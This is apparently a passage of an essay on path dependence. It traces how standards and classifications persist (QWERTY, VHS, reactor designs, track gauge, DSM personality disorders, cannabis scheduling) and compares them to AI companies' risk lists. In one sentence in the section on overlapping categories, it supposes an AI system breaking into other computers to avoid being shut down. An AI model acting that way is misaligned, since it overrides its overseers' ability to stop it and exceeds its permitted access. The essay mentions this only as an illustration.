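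Centola and colleagues say that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal. In their simulations it rises to 40 per cent if people weigh their last hundred encounters, compared with about twelve in the experiment, and falls below 10 per cent if people like the new option twice as much as the old. This suggests that a long history makes a convention harder to change, but that reformers with a better list may need fewer supporters. The experiment did not test whether groups can escape a bad standard, because neither name was better than the other.

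Other research does not agree on how large a minority must be to change a group's convention. *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* gives a range of 10 to 40 per cent from earlier studies, with some changes in English and Spanish usage needing as little as 0.3 per cent. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* describes an experiment with groups of twelve that included computer-controlled players committed to a new option. It attributes the pattern of change to people's habit of keeping their last choice and their attraction to whatever is gaining ground. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied norms that become harmful as people's preferences change. Many of their groups kept such a norm under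 pressure to conform, and groups did better when members shared an understanding of what they would gain by changing.

### How far students resemble AI companies

Companies choosing a risk list resemble these groups in that they are few, each decides for itself, and each gains something by matching the others. If twelve companies behaved like Centola's players, three determined ones could change the list for all of them. But Centola's confederates lost nothing by differing from the group, whereas a company that uses unusual categories pays for separate tests and may have to explain itself to regulators. Companies also don't meet at random and anonymously, and one large developer or authority may have more influence than several small firms.

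Companies can also talk to each other and to regulators. In one session of the paired game, with 20 students, players could first send a non-binding message about what they intended to do. Among players who preferred the same platform, these messages raised earnings from 89 to 95 per cent of the maximum. Messages should help less when they conflict. A player who hears that its partner wants to stay has reason to think the partner is less likely to switch, so the score at which leading makes sense rises slightly, from 6 to 6.2.

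*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes how real organisations, instead of acting separately, can negotiate in a standards body, follow a leader, or use converters and belong to more than one system at once. Each route has drawbacks, and negotiation takes time and money. Still, a company that can attend meetings, see a draft and report under two lists for a year faces much less risk than a student in an experiment who must guess what others will do. In this respect, the experiments probably overstate the difficulty of changing a risk list.

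In two other respects, the experiments probably understate how hard it is to leave a standard. Students could switch platforms at no cost beyond the entry fee, while a company that has built tests around its categories must replace some of them, even if everyone agrees to move on the same day. Students also knew from a table of numbers which platform was better. Companies and regulators have no such table, and they disagree about whether manipulation belongs on the list at all. Meetings can help them learn what others intend to do, but cannot provide the missing evidence about which danger is worse.

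Companies may also have nothing to gain from switching to a list that mostly protects the public, in which case talking might simply help them agree to keep the old one. Guarantees and messages help people who want to switch do so together, but they do little when companies would rather not switch. The change then has to come from someone who can require it.

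## What the typewriter keyboard and other famous cases show

Economists have argued since the mid-1980s about whether any real market has kept for long a standard that its users should have abandoned. Both sides cite the typewriter keyboard most often, partly because experimenters can measure how good a layout is by timing typists. Video recorders, nuclear reactors and railway track come up almost as often. Most of these cases have lasted far longer than any AI risk list, so they are better evidence about what happens over decades. They provide different evidence on each of the four claims: that an early choice persisted, that it did so because it came early, that something better was available, and that changing would have been worth the cost.

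### David's history of QWERTY

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The keys on Sholes's machine swung metal bars up against the underside of the paper, and bars struck in quick succession tended to clash and jam. Typists could not see the printing point, so a jammed machine might print the same letter repeatedly until someone lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent six years moving letters out of alphabetical order to reduce clashes. The arms maker E. Remington & Sons took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics made the last changes, which included putting R where the full stop had been so that a salesman could spell TYPE WRITER using only the top row.

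QWERTY's early lead was slight. The machine cost $125 in a depressed economy, the business nearly went bankrupt in 1878, and David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. The layout was meant to keep typebars from jamming, and rival engineers were building machines without typebars. Two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with a keyboard called the Ideal. The ten letters on its home row can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, and over the next ten years the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it too.

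David's explanation starts with touch typing, which typists developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Touch typing made the keyboard part of a larger system with three properties that together locked QWERTY in. Technical interrelatedness means the parts are useful only in combination: an office needs typists who know the keyboard on its machines, and typists want to learn the keyboard that most offices have. Economies of scale mean typing costs less overall as more offices and typing schools settle on one layout. Quasi-irreversibility means investments are expensive to undo. Typists who had memorised one layout found it hard to learn another, while manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

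With a risk list, replacing the tests and the staff's experience of running them is probably harder than rewriting the policy's headings, just as retraining typists is harder than rearranging keys.

David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". He was comparing the standard keyboard with a rival layout that August Dvorak, an education professor, had patented with W. L. Dealey in 1932. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard would gain enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work.

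### The Navy study and later tests

Liebowitz and Margolis, who criticised Arthur's model, doubted that figure. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they concluded from typing experiments, ergonomic research and the history of early competition that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative". In *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for the magazine Reason, they described their search for the Navy report. The Library of Congress and the National Archives could not produce it, but they eventually found a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International.

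The Navy's experimenters retrained 14 typists on newly overhauled Dvorak machines for two hours a day. They began at 32 words a minute and averaged 56 after 83 hours, a rise of 75 per cent. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent.

The two percentages are not comparable because the experimenters calculated them differently. For the Dvorak group, they compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, because three typists had scored zero at the start. People improve over their first few tests, so averaging those tests raised the starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Without it, the gain would be roughly 50 per cent, which is closer to the Dvorak group's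 gain but still smaller. Averaging the last four tests also hid some improvement, but the amount is unknown.

Other problems are harder to quantify. The experimenters did not record how they chose the QWERTY typists or whether anyone had overhauled their machines. The Dvorak typists had above-average dexterity but typed well below the Navy's standard of competence, so they may have had unusual room to improve with practice on any keyboard. The foreword also mentions two earlier experiments, which the authors set aside as "not truly fair tests". According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading expert in time and motion studies, conducted the 1944 experiment himself. Dvorak owned the patent and had received at least $130,000 from a Carnegie body for earlier research.

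Strong's 1956 study for the General Services Administration, the US agency that buys equipment for the government, was the most careful test of retraining. Ten government typists switched to Dvorak and trained for four hours a day. They needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then kept training while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill began extra practice on their own keyboard, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of retraining and should give its typists more QWERTY practice instead.

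Two later studies, which Liebowitz and Margolis also report, came much closer to Strong's result than to the Navy's.

| Study | Training on Dvorak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 83 hours | 75 per cent faster than at the start |
| Strong, 1956 | Well over 100 hours | Back to old QWERTY speed |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 hours | 2.6 per cent faster than on QWERTY |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours | Up to 97.6 per cent of old QWERTY speed |

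Even with the 2.6 per cent gain in speed at Western Electric, a typist would need about 4,000 hours of typing, or two years of full-time work, to recover 104 hours of training. This calculation favours Dvorak, because the study of six typists had no comparison group practising on QWERTY, and Strong found that such practice helps.

These studies cover people who already typed on QWERTY. Evidence about beginners is weaker. Time reported that pupils at the University of Chicago's demonstration school learned twice as fast on Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis object that Dvorak and colleagues compared such pupils with ordinary high school students of other ages, who took different tests in classes of different lengths. Even in those studies, the advantage seemed to shrink as training went on. Analyses of hand and finger movements found a difference of only a few percentage points between the two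 layouts. Dvorak could therefore still help new learners slightly, but far less than the Navy report claimed. Some accounts still repeat the Navy's result, including the BBC's *How did the qwerty keyboard become so popular?*, which cites the study as proof that Dvorak was vastly superior.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue from the behaviour of employers. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, it would return over 2,000 per cent a year, and a firm with a large typing pool would be unlikely to refuse. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this kind of reasoning circular, since it treats the fact that firms have not switched as evidence that they had nothing to gain. David had also explained in 1985 that an employer might refuse because a typist who leaves takes the new skill to another firm. That explanation works well for a small advantage that takes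 two years to repay but badly for one that takes ten days, because almost any employer would keep a typist long enough to profit.

### Whether QWERTY won by luck

A popular history of the typewriter credits QWERTY's success to one contest, in Cincinnati on 25 July 1888. Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer and supposedly the world's only touch typist, used a Remington to beat Louis Taub, who hunted for each key on a rival machine, the Caligraph. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found that such contests were common. Days after Cincinnati, McGurrin won in New York with 95.8 words a minute, against 95.2 for May Orr and 93.8 for M. Grant. In February 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and George McBride typed 129 while blindfolded.

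So QWERTY had skilled rivals and did not owe its position to one lucky match. Liebowitz and Margolis infer that the other keyboards had their chance and could not surpass it. But if the best Caligraph typists were at least as fast as the best Remington typists, the results fit equally well with several layouts being about equally good and something other than speed deciding between them. That could plausibly have been the growing supply of QWERTY typists, which David emphasised.

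Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, challenged the idea that the QWERTY layout was an accident. In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), he concluded that the layout was as close as its designers could get in 1873 to an optimal solution of "a serious but transient problem". In *QWERTY and the search for optimality* (2013), he reported that one of the developers kept using the trade secret behind the layout to look for improvements, which suggests deliberate design. Galbraith and Kay add in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) that the inventors' strategy for protecting their intellectual property also shaped the keyboard. Yasuoka (2016) rejects the common story that Sholes wanted to slow typists down, and points out that T and H, which English speakers often type together, are close to each other.

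If Kay is right, chance played a smaller part in QWERTY's origin than popular accounts suggest, but David's argument does not need the designers to have acted at random. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000) describes the pioneers of such systems as deliberate and often profit-seeking, but concerned with problems that later disappeared, which fits Kay's word "transient". QWERTY's success in dealing with jamming typebars explains why Remington used the layout in 1873, but not why people still use it on computers, which have no typebars.

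QWERTY is strong evidence that early choices persist, since the layout has lasted more than 150 years. There is reasonable evidence that its early start was the cause, because the skills of existing typists outlived the mechanical problem. The evidence for a much better alternative is poor, and tests of experienced typists suggest that switching would not have repaid its cost.

### Three degrees of path dependence

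Liebowitz and Margolis drew a general lesson from the keyboard dispute in a 1995 paper that divided path dependence into three degrees. They argued that writers often use evidence for the mild forms to make the serious one look common.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, because the result is as good as any other available. An example is someone who happens to part their hair on the left one day and then does so for life.

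Second-degree path dependence leads to regret that nobody could have prevented. The paper illustrates it with an imagined history in which buyers choose the VHS video format over Betamax, and Betamax later turns out to be better in ways nobody could have foreseen. The buyers are worse off than they might have been, but they chose sensibly given what people knew.

In third-degree path dependence, people end up with a worse result even though somebody knew enough to identify a better one and there was a feasible way to reach it. This would have happened if most buyers had preferred Betamax but each had wrongly believed that the others wanted VHS. It would also be happening today if everyone agreed that a switch would repay its cost but nobody switched.

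Liebowitz and Margolis consider only this last form a market failure. They expect it to be rare, because people who see a worthwhile improvement will usually pay someone to make it.

David replied that the definition excludes almost every case in advance. If everyone knows that switching would leave them all better off, even after its costs, rational people will already have switched. Cases that fit the definition would therefore be "as scarce as hens' teeth" however badly the original choice had turned out.

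A made-up example shows what the definition can leave out. Suppose a better standard would have cost its users 5 more at the start and been worth 100 more to them over its lifetime. Years later, switching to it costs 80. If they switch, they gain 20 and an observer sees no failure, although they spent 80 to fix a problem that 5 would have prevented. If switching costs 120 instead, they are right to stay, and again there is nothing to remedy. David would count the 80 spent in the first case, or the 100 lost in the second, as a consequence of the early choice.

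Liebowitz and Margolis can answer that they do count such a loss if somebody knew better at the start, since their definition covers past opportunities as well as present ones. That leaves cases in which nobody knew better but somebody might have found out. For these, David advises governments to keep options open and fund better information before a market settles on one option, instead of trying to pick the winner. He also faults the definition for neglecting remedies that a government could arrange but private parties could not.

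These costs can be large even when nobody calls them lock-in. David's example is the work programmers did before 2000 to fix software that could not handle the new date. He estimated that it would cost about $300 billion and saw this as the deferred cost of earlier decisions. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey replied that this was a small sum for the world economy. A gap in a risk list might similarly require years of spending on emergency tests and special rules for the missing danger, while the list itself stayed the same.

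For now, a mistake in a risk list would most likely be of the second degree. If manipulation turns out to be a grave danger, Anthropic's early decision to leave it off its list would be regrettable, but Liebowitz and Margolis would not necessarily call it an avoidable error, even though the European drafters included it. The omission would become an avoidable error if companies and regulators learned of the danger, could add the category at a reasonable cost, and still left it out.

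### Video recorders and nuclear reactors

In Arthur's 1990 account of video recorders, Betamax and VHS started at about the same time, and luck and corporate manoeuvring eventually tilted the market to VHS. He added that if Betamax was technically superior, the market had not chosen the best option. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute both the timing and the suggestion that Betamax was better. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The formats used very similar technology, but Sony wanted a cassette the size of a paperback, while JVC chose a larger one that held more tape. When RCA began selling VHS machines in the United States in the summer of 1977, they could record for four hours, while Betamax machines could record for only two.

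VHS was outselling Betamax within months. By mid-1979 it led by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1983 Betamax had 12 per cent of the world market. Buyers did not give up a better picture by choosing VHS. *Consumer Reports* rated VHS higher in two reviews, rated Betamax higher in one, and found no difference in another.

This case counts against the idea that an early lead is decisive, because the format that came first lost. There is also no good evidence that the market passed over a better alternative. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that buyers benefited from compatibility because they wanted to swap tapes and rent films, so an early buyer's choice could influence later ones. David accepts that the manufacturers acted deliberately but adds that neither side foresaw how important rental shops and pre-recorded films would become. A two-year head start was not enough against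 a rival with rich backers and an advantage that any customer could understand. A better AI risk list would have to replace an earlier one without such an obvious advantage.

Nuclear reactors give stronger evidence that early choices can have lasting effects. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both as a coolant and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Robin Cowan's 1990 study *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* traces their dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early for submarines and paid for much of its development. Light water therefore had a large head start when a civilian market appeared, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* also attributes the choice largely to factors outside the technology, and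 notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

Government support did not save those rivals to the light-water reactor. Britain and France tried for fifteen years to make gas-cooled graphite reactors the basis of nuclear power worldwide, according to a history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. The French sold the last such plant to Spain in 1967. By the end of 1975, light water dominated the world market, and only Canada's heavy-water design remained as a possible competitor.

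Critics can reasonably question Cowan's view that light water was inferior. Engineers learned to build light-water plants cheaply and run them reliably by building many of them, and nobody knows how good the other designs would have become with the same experience. Liebowitz and Margolis make a similar point about electric cars, arguing that no one can prove or disprove that a neglected technology would have won if people had invested in it. The reactor case therefore supports the claims that the dominant design persisted and that early events caused its dominance. It is uncertain whether a better alternative existed, and even less certain whether switching would be worthwhile.

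In a 1991 model, Cowan explained how a market can settle on one technology before anyone has the evidence to compare the options. Each use of a technology improves it and teaches people how good it is, so buyers keep choosing the one they know. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this would in principle be a third-degree failure, meaning an avoidable error, because a planner could have paid for more trials of the alternatives. They deny that anyone has convincingly documented a market that sustained such an error. AI risk categories have the same problem. If companies spend ten years testing for cyberattacks and hardly any time testing for manipulation, cyber tests will look more reliable, and their record will seem to justify the original priority.

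### Railway gauge

The best-documented case is track gauge, the distance between the two rails. Trains cannot easily pass between lines with different gauges, so workers have to move the freight to other wagons or find another way across the break. The standard gauge in much of the world is 4 feet 8½ inches, or 1,435 millimetres. Puffert traces it to George Stephenson, the English engineer who had worked with it on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for railways. Builders chose it for horse-drawn carts more than two hundred years ago, and trains now run on it at 300 kilometres an hour.

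Puffert (2000), in *The standardization of track gauge on North American railways, 1830-1890*, found that early railways chose gauges partly according to their engineers' different traditions and partly to match their neighbours. By the 1860s there were nine regions, each with its own common gauge. Railways within a region could exchange trains, but long-distance traffic met a change of gauge at the border. A line that converted alone would only have moved the change of gauge to its other end.

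Railways had more reason to remove breaks of gauge as they cooperated more and trade between regions grew. According to Puffert, the geographical pattern of gauges led them to settle on Stephenson's. In *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, Puffert (2001) compared a computer model of this process with the history of Britain, continental Europe, North America and Australia. Puffert concluded that chance events, reinforced by the advantage of using the same gauge as neighbouring railways, determined which gauge became standard in each region and how far it spread.

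The largest conversion took place in the American South, where railway companies changed 13,000 miles of track on 31 May and 1 June 1886 to match the rest of the country (Gross, 2017, *The Ties that Bind*). The companies belonged to a cartel, a group of firms that coordinate instead of competing, so they already had a way to agree on a date and on how to behave afterwards. The conversion closely resembles Arthur's island, where drivers all change sides of the road on the same morning, except that the companies needed no government order.

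In *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, Gross (2019) used freight records for individual routes to measure the effect. Railways took a large share of traffic from steamships, with larger shifts on shorter routes, but total shipments and prices did not change. Using a model, Gross argues that the cartel may explain both results, because it made the conversion possible and kept its members from competing away the gains. Investors apparently expected the companies to profit, since a Cato Institute brief of the same title, based on Gross's work, says share prices pointed to a windfall for Southern railways, especially those next to the old breaks.

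Of the cases here, railway gauge comes closest to supporting all four claims. Different gauges persisted for decades, early choices explain which regions used which gauge, and a region that traded with its neighbours was plainly better off sharing their gauge. The companies that converted evidently thought the change worth its cost. The benefit to their customers is less certain. Freight prices did not fall, although some shippers must have preferred rail to steamship once trains could run through. The inefficiency came from the breaks between gauges, which the South eliminated by converting to match the majority. The case does not show that Stephenson's gauge was worse than some other width.

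Joining the majority is much easier than persuading the majority to move. In the South, the railroads that paid for the conversion also gained the traffic, and they knew exactly which gauge to adopt. An AI company with an unusual risk list could similarly switch to a widely used one. But if the widely used list is the wrong one, its users would have to move together to something less familiar, and most of the gain would go to the public.

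Some gauge breaks have outlasted the technology that first ran across them. Puffert's later book, *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History*, describes breaks at national borders, and within India and Australia, as a continuing expense for trade. David regards keyboards and railway gauge as unusual, however, because both settled long ago and the systems around them are still in use. Most technical systems are disrupted more often, either from within or by political and cultural change. AI companies replace their models every few months, so the tests, staff skills and legal duties built around a risk list would have to last much longer than the models to keep the list in place, as track did for railway gauge and typists did for the keyboard.

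## How official classifications of illness and drugs have lasted for decades

Railway track and trained typists held old standards in place because they outlasted the machines around them. Official categories can have equally lasting supports, because lawmakers write them into statutes, hospitals print them on forms, insurers use them to decide payments, and colleges train people to use them. American psychiatrists have kept the same ten personality disorders in their manual since 1980. US law kept almost all cannabis in its strictest drug category from 1970 until April 2026. Experts criticised both classifications for most of that time.

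### What people build on a category

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, describe classifications as infrastructure, which people rely on every day and notice mainly when it fails. One of their main examples is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which countries use to record illnesses and causes of death. It grew out of a list that the French statistician Jacques Bertillon presented in 1893, and the World Health Organization (WHO) now maintains it. Bowker and Star trace an early limit of about 200 entries to a non-medical cause, the number of lines on Austrian census forms.

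Unlike a typist, who could buy a Dvorak machine and use it alone, a doctor cannot use a private list of diseases to bill an insurer or register a death, because the forms have boxes only for the official categories.

Bowker and Star also studied nursing researchers in Iowa who listed the tasks nurses do, partly so that hospitals would record and pay for work that managers had overlooked. Once a hospital has a code for a task, managers can budget for it, and the people who do the task have a reason to defend the code.

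South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 required officials to assign every person to a racial group. That group determined where people could live, whom they could marry and which schools their children attended. The categories fitted so badly that officials sometimes put members of one family into different groups, and many people applied for reclassification. Yet Parliament did not repeal the Act until 1991, as apartheid was ending. Later governments kept using similar categories to measure the inequality that apartheid had left.

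### Why politics is harder to reverse than a market

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, political scientist Pierson (2000) applied Arthur's argument about machines to laws and public institutions. He concluded that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets and often harder to escape. Someone who dislikes their employer can look for another job, but they usually have to obey a law they dislike until enough others help to change it, and each person will help only if the effort looks likely to succeed.

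Liebowitz and Margolis expect investors to pay for worthwhile switches. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better public institution or collect the long-term gains from setting one up. Elected politicians also tend to look no further than the next election. Pierson quotes David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who said in 1981 that he did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Likewise, a politician who changes an official category spends political capital now, mostly for a successor's benefit.

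Mistakes are also harder to see in politics than in business, where a bad product loses sales. An agency with a bad category gets no such obvious signal, and its staff tend to absorb evidence that fits the categories they know and filter out the rest. Some rules are also deliberately hard to change. The people who write them expect opponents to hold power later, so they bind their successors and often themselves.

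Pierson illustrates increasing returns with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red and one black, and the expected share of red stays at two-thirds however many draws follow. The hundredth draw moves the share by less than one percentage point. Unlike Arthur's market, the urn never goes entirely to one colour. It is a good model of research attention because each study of a disorder leaves questionnaires and data that later researchers can use, while neglected disorders still get an occasional study.

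Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's count of very large membership associations in the United States as evidence that organisations last. The count covers associations that at some time enrolled at least 1 per cent of the population, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above this threshold for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. But the other 30 had fallen below it, and some of the survivors may have lasted because people continued to like them.

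Governments can also order changes that buyers and sellers acting separately might never make. Pierson notes that Britain moved to the metric system by law, but gives this example little weight because the switch was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move together. Governments are less likely to be willing or able to order a change when leaving the old arrangement is also expensive.

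### Ten personality disorders that fit badly

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) defines mental disorders for clinicians, researchers and courts in the United States. Its 1980 edition included eleven personality disorders, which are lasting patterns of thinking, feeling and relating to others that cause distress or interfere with ordinary life. Ten of them, including borderline, narcissistic and antisocial personality disorder, are still in the current edition. For each, the manual lists the criteria and the minimum number that a patient must meet.

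Zimmerman, Rothschild and Chelminski (2005), in *The Prevalence of DSM-IV Personality Disorders in Psychiatric Outpatients*, interviewed 859 patients and found that 31.4 per cent had at least one of the ten personality disorders. Most of these patients had more than one, whereas most would have only one if the ten were separate illnesses.

The manual also had a leftover label, "personality disorder not otherwise specified", for people who clearly had a problem but did not fit any of the ten. When Zimmerman and colleagues counted those patients too, the share with any personality disorder rose to 45.5 per cent. So about three in ten patients with a personality disorder fitted none of the specific categories.

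A single category can also cover very different people. A patient has borderline personality disorder if they meet at least five of nine criteria, which include unstable relationships, impulsive behaviour, self-harm and a constant feeling of emptiness. The number of ways to meet five, six, seven, eight or all nine is

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

Two patients who each meet five criteria might have only one in common. The 1980 edition required five of eight criteria, which allows 93 combinations. The association added a ninth criterion in 1994, which nearly tripled that number. Obsessive-compulsive personality disorder requires four of eight criteria, so two people with that diagnosis might share none.

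The figure of 256 makes the problem look worse than it is. Real patients fall into far fewer combinations, because several statistical studies have found that people who meet one of the nine borderline criteria tend to meet others. Galatzer-Levy and Bryant (2013) used the same arithmetic to count 636,120 ways to have post-traumatic stress disorder, yet few psychiatrists want to abolish that diagnosis.

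### Two bodies, two decisions

The association's expert group proposed a replacement that would keep six of the ten categories, rate how badly a patient's sense of self and relationships were impaired, and score 25 traits such as hostility and impulsivity. Two members, Roel Verheul and John Livesley, resigned in 2012 because they thought the scheme was confusing and poorly supported by evidence. On 1 December 2012 the association's Board of Trustees voted to keep the existing categories. According to the manual, the board wanted to "preserve continuity with current clinical practice". The association put the new model in a separate section of the 2013 edition, for approaches that need more study.

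*Personality disorder in DSM-5* (Zachar, Krueger and Kendler, 2016), which draws on the memories of people involved, describes disputes within the expert group and between it and the committees above it. One dispute was about how much evidence a change needed. The reformers had to show that their model was valid, but nobody had to show this for the old categories, which earlier committees had written largely from clinical experience.

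The WHO had much the same evidence and went further. Its working group, led by the British psychiatrist Peter Tyrer, proposed abolishing all the separate types of personality disorder. Member states approved the eleventh edition, ICD-11, in 2019, and it took effect in 2022. Under ICD-11, a clinician first decides whether the patient has a personality disorder and then grades it as mild, moderate or severe. The clinician can add any of five traits, such as detachment or disinhibition.

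Specialists in borderline personality disorder objected that treatments, clinics and research depended on that diagnosis, and the WHO agreed to let clinicians record a "borderline pattern" as well. The WHO dropped the other types, which had far fewer treatments and clinics.

The two bodies had to satisfy different people. The psychiatric association answers to American psychiatrists, who use its manual every day and would have had to relearn part of it at once. The WHO also writes for health workers in countries with few psychiatrists, who would find one severity scale easier than ten lists of criteria. The WHO's scheme was also simpler, and its member states could approve the new edition without switching straight away. The United States, for instance, took until 2015 to adopt an edition the WHO had approved in 1990.

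One comparison cannot show which of these differences was decisive, and the trustees may have been right to reject a clumsy proposal. But when the experts disagreed, the association kept the existing list, whatever its faults. This is the status quo bias that Pierson describes. American clinicians still use the ten categories.

Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, wrote in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (2010) that better categories were slow to emerge because funders, journals and drug regulators expected researchers to use the diagnoses in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Researchers therefore collected little of the data that might have pointed to different groupings. Hyman called the result an "epistemic prison".

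### Three tests of a bad category

The personality disorders suggest three things to check in any classification, including a list of AI dangers.

*Overlap* means that cases fall under two headings much more often than chance would explain. If 100 of 1,000 patients have disorder A and 200 have disorder B, about 20 would have both if the disorders were unrelated. If 60 have both, the categories may be splitting one condition in two. They may also be sound, since one illness can cause another, as diabetes can cause heart disease. In an AI risk list, a system that broke into other computers to avoid being shut down would count as both cyber offence and loss of control. A few such cases would do no harm, but if most cyber incidents were like this, separating the two categories would not be useful.

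*A large residual class* means that many cases end up under "other". This is probably the most useful of the three for AI because it can show that a list is missing something. The equivalent would be the share of serious AI incidents that fit none of the named risks. Accident reports under the European chapter do not use the four named risks, so somebody would have to re-sort them to find that share. The test also misses any harm that nobody records.

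*Unlike cases grouped together* means that members of one category need different treatment. CBRN is an obvious candidate, because nuclear weapons need rare materials that governments already guard, while a biological weapon may depend more on knowledge. OpenAI has already split the category. To find such categories, it is better to ask whether the same test or safeguard works for every member than to count possible combinations, such as the 636,120 symptom combinations for post-traumatic stress.

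All three tests depend on counting cases, and the most serious AI dangers have produced few or none. For now, reviewers would have to use minor incidents, near misses and AI test results, which may not resemble the disasters the lists are meant to prevent. A category can also fail all three tests and still be better than any available replacement.

### Cannabis in Schedule I

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted safety even under medical supervision. It includes cannabis, heroin and LSD. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances*, people can legally make, supply or possess Schedule I drugs only in federally approved studies, while doctors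 can generally prescribe drugs in the other four schedules. Congress can move a drug between schedules by passing a law, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can do so through an administrative procedure.

Cannabis's place in Schedule I was provisional at first. Roger Egeberg, a senior health official, advised Congress to leave it there "at least until the completion of certain studies now underway". In 1972 a commission set up under the same Act recommended ending criminal penalties for possessing small amounts for personal use, but President Nixon rejected the advice.

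That year NORML, a group that campaigns for legal marijuana, petitioned to change the drug's classification. Officials refused to consider the petition, saying an international drug treaty barred them from granting it, and NORML had to go to court several times to get a hearing. In 1988 the DEA's own administrative judge, Francis Young, recommended moving marijuana to Schedule II and called it "one of the safest therapeutically active substances known to man". The head of the DEA overruled Young the following year, and later petitions also failed.

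| Petitioner | Filed | Final refusal |
|---|---|---|
| NORML | 1972 | 1992 |
| Jon Gettman, a former head of NORML | 1995 | 2001 |
| Coalition for Rescheduling Cannabis | 2002 | 2011 |
| Governors of Washington and Rhode Island | 2011 | 2016 |

In about 40 of the 44 years between 1972 and 2016, at least one petition was waiting for a final answer.

The effort to reschedule marijuana began when President Biden ordered a review in October 2022. According to the FDA Law Blog, the health department recommended Schedule III in August 2023, and the Justice Department proposed the move in May 2024, which drew over 43,500 public comments. The DEA invited 25 participants to a hearing, according to the Moritz College of Law's *Federal Marijuana Reform Timeline* (2026), but a judge suspended it in January 2025 before any testimony.

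President Trump issued an order on rescheduling marijuana on 18 December 2025, and on 23 April 2026 the Justice Department moved some of it out of Schedule I. Schedule III now includes marijuana in medicines approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and marijuana covered by a state medical licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, including what the order calls "unlicensed bulk marijuana". The health department had recommended moving the plant as a whole, according to NORML's *Justice Department Moves to Federally Reschedule State-Approved Medical Cannabis Products* (2026). Two identical plants can now be in different schedules if only one grower has a medical licence.

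The rest of the category was still under dispute in late 2026. The DEA opened a new hearing on 29 June and, according to Law360's *DEA Picks Only Pot Foes To Join Rescheduling Hearings*, admitted only outside parties thought to oppose moving marijuana to Schedule III. The agency had refused every earlier petition but now argued for the move. Its 50-page closing brief attacked the credibility of nearly every opposing witness, according to Hasse's *Marijuana Rescheduling* (2026).

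In September the judge, Derek Julius, paused the case to consider a report by the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, that had found gaps in the written procedures for scheduling drugs. In October he refused to reopen the hearing, which had already produced over 2,500 pages of testimony, but allowed more briefs, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). Angell reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026) that the parties had filed these by 6 November and that Julius had not yet made a recommendation.

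In May, MMJ (2026), a group of related companies that includes MMJ BioPharma Labs, asked a federal appeals court to review the April order. Its petition cites a 1977 ruling from NORML's original case. In late November, the DEA was contesting lawsuits by marijuana businesses over the new rules, according to *DEA pushes back on cannabis biz lawsuits over rescheduling rules* (Angell, 2026).

### How the category kept out evidence against it

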